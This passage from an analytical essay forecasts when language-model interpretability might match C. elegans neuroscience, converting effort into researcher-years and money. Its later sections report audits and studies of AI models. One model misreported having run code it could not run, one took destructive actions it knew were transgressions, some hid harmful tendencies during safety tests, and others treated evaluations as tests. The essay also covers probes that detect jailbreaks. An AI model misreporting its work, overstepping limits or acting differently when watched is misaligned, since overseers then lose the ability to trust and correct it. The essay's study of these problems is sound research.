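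and interpretability has to accumulate the same amount. Because effective effort grows at λg instead of g, the time becomes

T = ln(1 + λgN / L^λ) / (λg)

where N is the biologists' effective effort. For this invented case of 10,000 researcher-years:

| λ | Biologists' effective effort | Time at 21% growth | Time if effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 14.7 years | 4.1 years |
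| 0.75 | 2,659 | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 707 | 20.6 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | 144 | 29.7 | 11.7 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Within the working range, the correction adds two to six years at 21% growth. Applying λ = 0.5 to interpretability but leaving the biologists' 10,000 researcher-years unadjusted would give 47 years instead of 20.6.

The correction is larger when a very small team did the biological work. Suppose two people spent 22 years on the worm's touch response, or 44 researcher-years. With λ = 1, the 122 interpretability researchers would match that effort in about four months. With λ = 0.5, they would need 2.8 years, because 122 people would get in each other's way much more than two did.

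Effective effort also depends on how the work is divided. With λ = 0.5, 120 people working on one problem have an effective effort of 11, while the same people split into twelve teams of ten on separate problems have a total of 38. Most published values of λ describe whole economies or industries, so they suit a comparison between whole fields better than one between a small laboratory and a field.

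### The case for plain years

The bottom row of the table, with λ = 0, is the calendar-time comparison. The biologists took 50 years, so interpretability also takes 50 years, however many people work on it. Anyone who applies biology's timescale directly to interpretability is in effect assuming either that extra effort makes no difference or that the two fields have had similar effort and tools. Some people defend the practice with arguments worth considering.

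One argument for using elapsed years is that they include delays nobody can itemise, such as a grant that fell through or a result that took two years to reproduce. Forecasts built from components tend to omit these delays. The early proofreading rate for the fly's brain, for example, implied 22 person-years of work, but the job took about 33. However, the delays in elapsed years are specific to biology. About 35 of the 40 years since the worm's wiring map were spent waiting for tools to perturb and record its neurons, and interpretability researchers can already do both in the networks they study. Any delays they face can't be estimated from the worm's history.

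Elapsed time is also easier to verify. Anyone can look up when the Royal Society published the wiring map, while estimates of how many people worked on worm behaviour in 1985 range from 12 to 630. This advantage is limited, because someone still has to choose which events to date. The worm's durations range from 15 to 63 years, a factor of four, while the estimates of researcher-years range from 3,700 to 57,000, a factor of 15.

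Forecasters should worry most that a motivated author can choose a conversion's many adjustable numbers to suit a conclusion. In the table, changing only λ and the growth rate g turns one 50-year case into anything from 4 to 50 years. Forecasts in calendar time involve fewer choices, but an author still chooses the start date, the finish line and the cases. Those choices alone put the optimist's and the pessimist's forecasts for the worm 55 years apart. Publishing the range of λ and g before calculating any dates would guard against this abuse better than giving up on conversion.

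Critics of calendar time answer that it mixes up staffing, tools and neglect. It counts a year the same for a field of five people as for a field of five thousand. This is true, but it is a problem only if effort drives progress. With λ = 0.5, the larger field makes about 32 times as much progress in that year, but with λ = 0.2 it makes only about four times as much.

Erdil and colleagues tested whether effort matters at all. For US productivity, they could not reject λ = 0, so the data do not show that the number of researchers mattered. This is weak evidence either way, because the same data are also compatible with λ = 2.

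In chess, Erdil and colleagues could reject λ = 0. They fitted one model that used the number of tests and one that ignored it to the first 80% of the data, then compared how well each predicted the rest. The model that used the tests gave the later data a likelihood about 16 times as high. They call this a slight advantage, and they chose the cut-off so that the jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network, fell in the first part.

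They also warn that effort may follow progress instead of causing it, because people join an area when it looks promising. This may have happened in interpretability, where several organisations started up soon after sparse autoencoders began to work. If so, a correlation between staffing and results would overstate what the next hundred researchers will add.

On balance, effort is the better unit for comparing fields as different in size and tools as worm research and interpretability, because progress should depend on how many people work in a field. Calendar time is the right unit for serial steps that take a fixed time however many people are available. It also works when two fields started with similar staffing and grew at similar rates, because they will have accumulated about the same effort after the same number of years. In other cases it is a useful check. If a conversion shortens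 50 years to 5, the forecaster should be able to say which delays disappeared and why.

### The worm stays the same

Both units depend on the object of study staying the same. *C. elegans* has the same 302 neurons today as it did when Brenner asked for his first culture, so a worm researcher can build on results from 1985.

AI models change far faster. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined which models had led its capabilities index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 different models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest lead after GPT-4's was o1's, at 98 days.

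The seven-week figure exaggerates the change somewhat, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated top score as a change of leader. According to its later analysis, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 2 points in seven weeks. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June 2026, was 12 points wide. Many changes of leader were therefore too small to be statistically significant, and Epoch AI notes that counting only significant ones would make several leads longer.

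A researcher who studies only one company's models gets little more time. After releasing Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and Fable 5 by 9 June 2026, an average of one every seven weeks.

A saved copy of a network, unlike an animal, stays exactly as it was, so researchers who want to explain how a network can work at all may as well choose an old, small one. But if the goal is to understand the leading model, the delay matters. At 14 points a year, an explanation that takes two years to produce describes a model that is 28 points behind, roughly the gap between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Pro.

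The formula can include this. Suppose that explaining the leading model would take 10,000 researcher-years today and that the requirement grows at a rate h. Researchers catch up when

L × (e^(gT) − 1) / g = E × e^(hT)

If 122 FTE researchers start the work, staffing grows by 21% a year and the effort required grows by 10% a year, researchers need 28.9 years to finish, about twice as long as for a model that stays the same. If the effort required also grows by 21% a year, they never catch up, and their accumulated effort never exceeds 6.4% of what they need. Both results are optimistic because they assume that everything researchers learn about one model remains true of the next.

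### Counting in model generations

An alternative is to forecast in model generations rather than years. For example, explaining a certain kind of behaviour might take five generations, however long those last. This suits safety decisions, since a company has to decide about each model before releasing it. It also fits how the tools improve, because new models can take over more of the labelling and reading.

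How long ten generations last depends on the definition of "generation". If each change at the top of Epoch AI's index counts as a new generation, ten last about 16 months at the median rate. If each new whole number in OpenAI's GPT series counts, ten would last 24 years at the pace of GPT-4 to GPT-5, which took 29 months. A fixed gain in capability, such as 14 points on the index, is a better definition because it doesn't depend on how companies name their products.

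The unit also works only if enough knowledge carries over from one model to the next. Let c be the share of the existing explanation that still holds for the new model, and w the researcher-years of work the field adds before the following one. If every generation is alike, the total settles at

w / (1 − c)

Suppose a full explanation takes 1,000 researcher-years. If a new model comes out every seven weeks, 122 researchers add 16.4 researcher-years between releases, so they can keep up only if at least 98.4% of the explanation survives each one. If a new model comes out once a year, they add 122 researcher-years and can lose about 12% each time. These requirements are almost the same, because losing 1.6% every seven weeks also adds up to about 12% a year. Frequent releases are therefore a problem only if together they make more than about 12% of the explanation obsolete in a year.

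Methods are likely to carry over best from one generation of models to the next. Researchers can calculate attribution graphs for a new model with existing software, although they must first train new tools to extract its features. A language model can produce new labels for a fraction of a cent each, so the old ones don't need to carry over. The explanations that people spent hours working out are expensive to replace, and they carry over only if different models learn much the same features and circuits. Anyone who forecasts in model generations has to state that assumption.

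Even a model of the same family may differ in important ways. The rise of 14 points a year began with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI gives only 6 points a year for other models. An explanation of how a model completes a short sentence about Dallas may still be correct for a reasoning model but cover very little of what it does.

Researchers could measure c directly. They would write down what each of their explanations of one model predicts will happen when a part is removed or changed, then run the same interventions on the corresponding parts of its successor before studying it further. The share of correct predictions would be an estimate of c. In the gene screens, the comparable correlation between leukaemia cells and eye cells was only 0.37. If successive language models resemble each other only as much as those two cell lines do,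 a field of 122 people will have to start over several times a year.

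## A full conversion, checked against what interpretability has achieved

The nervous system of *C. elegans* is better documented than any other, so it can serve as a worked example of the whole method. The endpoint is a model of the entire nervous system that correctly predicts how the worm responds to interventions nobody has tried. The equivalent in interpretability is an account of a language model's internals that predicts the effects of new patches. Nobody has reached this endpoint for the worm, so the totals cover only the work done so far, and the dates derived from them are the earliest the comparison allows.

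### Four units, four sets of dates

The low figure for calendar time is the 5 years since 2021, when worm researchers first had all the main tools. The middle figure is the 40 years since the wiring map, and the high figure is the 63 years since Brenner's letter. The implied dates add these spans to 2021, when Anthropic's researchers began reverse-engineering language models.

For researcher-years, the low figure is 1,200. It assumes that 300 people work on worm behaviour today and counts only their effort since 2021. The middle and high figures, 10,000 and 20,000, both lie within the working range for six decades of research. Interpretability had put in about 400 researcher-years by the end of 2025, which leaves 9,600 to go for the middle figure. With 122 FTE and growth of 21% a year, that takes

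ln(1 + 0.191 × 9,600 / 122) / 0.191 ≈ 14.5 years

or the middle of 2040.

The worm experiments by Randi and colleagues observed 26% of all pairs of neurons. The table shows how many tests interpretability researchers would need to cover 26% of pairs of features, at an invented rate of 3 billion tests a year. The low figure is based only on features active together during one behaviour, the middle figure on those active together somewhere in a million tokens of text, and the high figure on all 30 million features.

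For money, each worm researcher-year costs $166,000, the rate implied by the cost of the wiring map, and each interpretability researcher-year costs $300,000.

| Unit | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 5 (2026) | 40 (2061) | 63 (2084) |
| Researcher-years | 1,200 (2030) | 10,000 (2040) | 20,000 (2044) |
| Tests needed for 26% coverage | 230 million (2026) | 23 billion (2033) | 230 trillion (about 79,000) |
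| Dollars, 2025 prices | $0.2 billion (2027) | $1.7 billion (2037) | $3.3 billion (2041) |

The dollar dates come three years before the researcher-year dates only because interpretability researchers are paid more. Taken literally, they imply that doubling everyone's salary would bring the answer sooner. The low coverage date is flawed because explaining one behaviour is much less than the finish line requires. I would use the researcher-year row for the forecast and the others as checks on it.

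The researcher-year row still has errors in both directions. It is too low because the worm model is unfinished, and too high because most of the 10,000 researcher-years went into other questions about worm behaviour. The figure is a minimum for what worm neuroscience as a whole will have used by the time somebody succeeds, but a team working only on the model might need less.

Here is how solid the inputs are:

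| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the letter, the map and the last main tool | 1963, 1986, 2021 | Measured |
| Worm neuron pairs observed | 23,433 of 90,902 | Measured |
| Interpretability staff in 2025 | 122 FTE | Estimated, possibly half the true number |
| Growth in staff | 21% a year | Estimated for all technical AI safety |
| Cost of a worm researcher-year | $166,000 | Estimated |
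| Share of worm laboratories studying behaviour, and their size | 10–30%, 3–6 FTE | Guessed |
| Cost of an interpretability researcher-year | $300,000 | Guessed |
| Patches per year | 10 million | Guessed |

Only the calendar-year row rests entirely on measured numbers, which explains much of its appeal.

Estimating the effort from the number of circuits in an AI model gives a similar total. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. At three hours of human effort each, a million circuits would take 1,500 researcher-years, or 6,000 if only one attempt in four succeeds. At that success rate, two million circuits would take 12,000 researcher-years, close to the worm's 10,000. The agreement is partly luck, since "millions" could as easily mean nine million, but it makes the middle figure look less arbitrary.

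### Which input moves the date most

Changing one input at a time, starting from the middle researcher-year forecast of 2040, gives these dates:

| Change | New date |
|---|---|
| Worm effort is 4,000 researcher-years | 2035 |
| Worm effort is 20,000 researcher-years | 2044 |
| Only worm effort since 2021 counts | 2035 |
| Interpretability has twice the staff and twice the past effort | 2037 |
| Staff grows by 32% a year | 2037 |
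| Staff grows by 10% a year | 2048 |
| Staff does not grow | 2104 |
| Effective labour, including AI, grows by 90% a year | 2032 |
| Effective labour triples every year | 2030 |
| λ = 0.5, so that extra researchers add less | 2044 |
| The work required grows by 10% a year | 2054 |
| The work required grows by 21% a year | Never |

People would argue most about the worm total, but changing it fivefold moves the forecast date by only about eight years. The date depends more on how fast the field grows and how fast its target becomes harder to explain. The forecast is 2040 if the difficulty stays constant and 2054 if each year's leading model takes 10% more work to explain than the last.

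Removing the years of waiting for tools takes away 58 of the 63 years. If the number of worm researchers grew by a constant percentage each year, it takes away only about 60% of the researcher-years, because most of the researchers were working recently.

The forecasts for 2030 and 2032 depend on AI doing a large part of the research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, gives some reason to doubt that AI is doing this on the necessary scale yet. By the company's own measures, AI had not yet produced a lasting doubling in the speed at which the company develops models. These measures cover AI development in general, so interpretability could be an exception, but anyone who assumes that effective labour in interpretability triples every year should have evidence for it.

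The result is far more sensitive to coverage than to any of this. Changing only the set of relevant pairs increases the wait from 28 days to 77,000 years. Researchers can use the unit to rank two experimental designs for the same goal, but they can't use it to estimate a date until they agree on which interactions matter.

### What a forecaster would have predicted in 2021

A conversion that claims to predict 2040 ought to be able to predict 2026. Suppose that a forecaster had applied each unit at the start of 2021, when the later headcount puts 40 FTE in interpretability organisations. With growth of 21% a year, the field would put in about 330 researcher-years over the next five years. (The headcount later came to 406.)

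The whole-worm model is no use for this test, because nearly every unit correctly predicts that nobody would have finished by 2026. The exception is the low calendar figure of 5 years, which wrongly predicted a finished account by then. By the middle figure, the field would have done about 3% of the necessary work by 2026.

The worm's touch response is a sharper test because researchers finished reverse-engineering it. The work took about 22 years and between 40 and 120 researcher-years. I also assume it took about 1,000 experiments, which is a guess.

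| Unit | Touch response | Prediction for interpretability by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 22 | No behaviour explained until 2043 |
| Researcher-years | 40–120 | 3 to 8 behaviours explained |
| Dollars | $7–20 million | 5 to 15 behaviours explained |
| Coverage | All active pairs for one behaviour | About 17 behaviours explained |
| Number of experiments | 1,000 | 50,000 behaviours explained |

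Nobody could have made the coverage prediction in 2021, because it depends on a feature count that researchers obtained only later. A forecaster could have made the other predictions with information available then, but would have had to guess how many patches the field would run.

### The first explanations, 2021 to 2025

Interpretability researchers got their first results on language models much sooner than the time spent on the worm would suggest. Amodei recalls that Anthropic's team "immediately" found mechanisms for copying and for continuing a sequence. Progress then stalled on neurons that respond to many unrelated concepts, until sparse autoencoders offered a way to separate the concepts.

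Some of the resulting features were quite subtle. One represented literal or figurative hedging or hesitation, and another represented genres of music that express discontent. Researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, about 3% of the billion that Amodei thinks even a small model might contain.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced circuits for selected prompts. Besides the steps linking Dallas to Austin, they found how a model plans ahead for a rhyme and how it shares concepts between languages. Amodei said that researchers had found a small number of circuits by hand.

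The small number of behaviours that interpretability has explained is consistent with an estimate of 3 to 8, and about as consistent with 5 to 15, but clearly inconsistent with 50,000. Converting by calendar time also fails, because it implies that no behaviour would be explained before 2043, or before 2036 if the clock starts with the 2014 work on image networks.

How badly calendar time fails depends on whether tracing a prompt is as much of an achievement as explaining the touch response. Chalfie and Sulston's explanation held for worms in general, and killing the cells abolished the response. The attribution graphs covered part of the computation for prompts the researchers chose, and gave satisfying results for about one in four. The calendar prediction would still stand if no language-model behaviour counted as fully explained by 2026, but that standard seems too harsh, because it would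 mean denying that interventions on the "Texas" features had confirmed anything.

The success of researcher-years is modest evidence at best, because the range for the touch response depends on a guess about staffing in the 1970s and "a small number" could cover many values. The backtest is more useful for ruling out the number of experiments as a unit than for choosing between labour and money.

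### Why DeepMind turned away from sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing whether the features found by sparse autoencoders were useful, and it made sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of the results. Counting features would have made interpretability's progress look very impressive.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a task that mattered to people outside interpretability. They chose detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, including prompts that use jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to do what it should refuse. They compared features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal values and learns the weights from labelled examples. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 others from different datasets, which contained jailbreaks the classifiers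 had not seen.

The team expected features to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Here is what happened:

- The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts.
- A classifier that used a single feature could not even fit the training examples.
- Classifiers with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.
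- Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.
- A linear probe did worse when it worked from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity, which suggests that the autoencoder had thrown away relevant information.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison. Smith and colleagues point out that this may have helped the linear probe, which could otherwise have learned to rely on the brackets.

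Smith and colleagues based their decision to abandon the method on more than one experiment. Other groups had reported disappointing results when they used autoencoders to steer models or make them forget things, and the successes came mostly from narrow or contrived settings. Smith and colleagues also doubted that a model contains a single set of "true concepts" for an autoencoder to find. They still expected autoencoders to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, but thought the field had over-invested in them.

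The researcher Sam Marks objected to the test, arguing that even an autoencoder that split a model's activity perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce classifiers that generalise much better than ordinary probes. He is right that the experiment gives little evidence about whether features are real, but it gives more about whether they are useful, which is what DeepMind had to decide.

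It is hard to tell whether features are real because nobody has a list of the correct ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this lack of ground truth a critical challenge and examines whether autoencoders do better than random baselines.

Cost per mapped part is not a valid measure of progress for a conversion. Interpretability had done very well by that measure, mapping tens of millions of features at less than a cent each, but a cheap probe trained on a few thousand examples then did better than those features on a practical problem. Biologists had a similar experience with the worm's wiring map.

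### Reading a model's unspoken words

The most striking recent result comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026), which did not use a catalogue of features. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words a model's internal state disposes it to produce, now or later, even if it never produces them.

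A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates an internal state. The final state determines the next word. For each layer, the researchers calculate how much a small change in the state at that layer changes the final state:

J = average of (change in the final state / change in the state at this layer)

The average covers all later positions in the text and a thousand varied prompts, so that J reflects the model's general tendencies rather than its behavior on one prompt. To read a state, the researchers multiply it by J, convert the result into a score for every word or word piece in the model's vocabulary, and look at the highest-scoring ones.

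When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In a model that other training had made prone to writing malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". During safety tests it sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", and when the researchers removed these representations, the model could show harmful tendencies it had concealed.

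Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word piece, although they have extensions for longer phrases. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the part it can read. Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model, so outsiders can try the method.

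The lens changes how much work the conversion has to count. It needs one matrix per layer and no labels, because each direction is already paired with a word. A 2021 estimate of the cost of finding, labelling and connecting a billion features would have included work that this method avoids. No one can predict when such shortcuts will be found, and they are the main reason to treat 2040 as a loose estimate even if every input is right.

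### Interpretability in pre-release audits

Anthropic now uses interpretability to check models before it releases them, which is closer to Amodei's "MRI for AI" than anything the field could do in 2021. In 2025 he described an early trial in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively.

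In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware of transgressing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes a more systematic audit. It used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal state at a given token into a description in ordinary English. The audit went as follows:

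1. Anthropic's behavioural monitoring flagged transcripts that looked concerning, mostly from an early version of the model.
2. An investigator based on Claude read each transcript with the tool and looked for places where the internal state differed from what the model had said.
3. Claude grouped the findings into patterns.
4. People reviewed the groups and the flagged behaviours.

In one transcript, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run code. The descriptions of its internal state at that point referred to inventing a story about having run the experiment. In another transcript, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, but the descriptions suggested that it saw the conversation as a graded exercise. Anthropic concluded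 that none of the patterns indicated significant misalignment.

These are real diagnoses, but they don't show how many problems the tool would miss. The audit mainly examined transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so it was better suited to explaining suspicious behaviour than to finding problems with no outward sign. The descriptions also come from a neural network and could be wrong.

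By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting numbers from this kind of audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a second model scored it from 1 to 10 for whether the audited model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. A score of 6 or higher required a link to something the audited model did. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

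cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That is a fair complaint, and it shows how far the practice still is from the worked example's finish line. A model that predicts responses to new interventions would have to predict what Mythos 5.2 does when it stops believing that it is in a test.

### Would partial understanding be enough?

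Many interpretability researchers would say that the worm model is the wrong goal for them. Smith and colleagues argue that debugging strange failures or detecting deception does not require finding all of a model's true features, and that "a decent approximation" might be enough. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that his team had given up on complete understanding and now picks goals that matter for safety, measuring progress on tasks that researchers can test on today's models. His example was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering of the model's activity worked better than more complex methods.

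If they are right, the 10,000 researcher-years overstate the work required, perhaps by a large factor. The touch response would then be a better comparison. If each achievement of that size takes 40 to 120 researcher-years, the 122 researchers counted for 2025 could produce one to three a year. The audits suggest that this much effort does produce useful partial results. Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in AI Frontiers that the returns were "roughly nonexistent", which was defensible in May 2025 but is harder to defend after the audits of 2026.

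The reply works better for some safety goals than for others. A linear probe for harmful intent needs labelled examples, and people can write thousands of them. But nobody has a labelled set of the ways a future model might deceive its developers. Partial understanding can therefore be enough to monitor for a known problem, but to claim that a model has no serious hidden problem, researchers need to know what the unexplained part does. The worm model is a reasonable comparison for that claim.

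Forecasters also have to set a partial goal in advance. Otherwise, they can declare that whatever the field has achieved by 2030 is enough.

### Amodei's dates

In April 2025, Amodei bet that a reliable "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Interpretability would reach the equivalent of the worm research's endpoint in 2040 on the middle researcher-year forecast, or in 2061 on calendar time alone.

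His dates are easier to assess after converting them into effort. With 21% growth, the field will have accumulated these totals:

| Date | Statement | Researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems | About 700 |
| April 2030 | Early end of Amodei's bet | About 1,200 |
| April 2035 | Late end of Amodei's bet | About 3,500 |

Amodei's bet implies that reliable diagnosis needs between 1,200 and 3,500 researcher-years. The lower number equals the low estimate for the worm, and the higher one is slightly below the working range of 4,000 to 20,000. The bet is optimistic but compatible with the conversion, because diagnosis is easier than predicting the response to any intervention. Faster growth, or AI that does much of the reading, would make it more plausible.

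The 2027 goal looks much harder. It leaves about 300 more researcher-years after the end of 2025, fewer than the field had already used. Checking the word "most" also requires a known total of flaws. Anthropic could establish one by planting many different flaws in models, then report the share that investigators find with interpretability tools when they have no suspicious behaviour to start from. The audit of Mythos 5.1 gives no such figure.

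In the same system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A developer whose tools already detected most problems would have less reason to be uncertain, so the goal was probably still some way off in September 2026. But the audits have improved quickly, and a good result on planted flaws would be a strong reason to estimate an earlier date.

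### Checking somebody else's conversion

- Find the result that stops the clock in biology and check that interpretability still has to produce something like it. A wiring map fails this test.
- Look for unfinished cases. If there are none, the durations are too short, and if the author treats them as finished, the totals are minimums.
- Check that both fields use the same measure, such as headcount on both sides, and that AI's work counts only once.
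- See whether the author removed the time spent waiting for tools that interpretability already has, and removed the effort of those years instead of a matching share of the total.
- Find the input with the weakest evidence, halve it and double it, and see what happens to the date.
- Ask whether the target is one saved model or whichever model is currently the best. For a moving target, the author needs a growth rate for the work as well as for the staff.
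- Apply the same method from 2021. If it predicts no explained behaviour by 2026, or tens of thousands, it is unlikely to do better for 2040.
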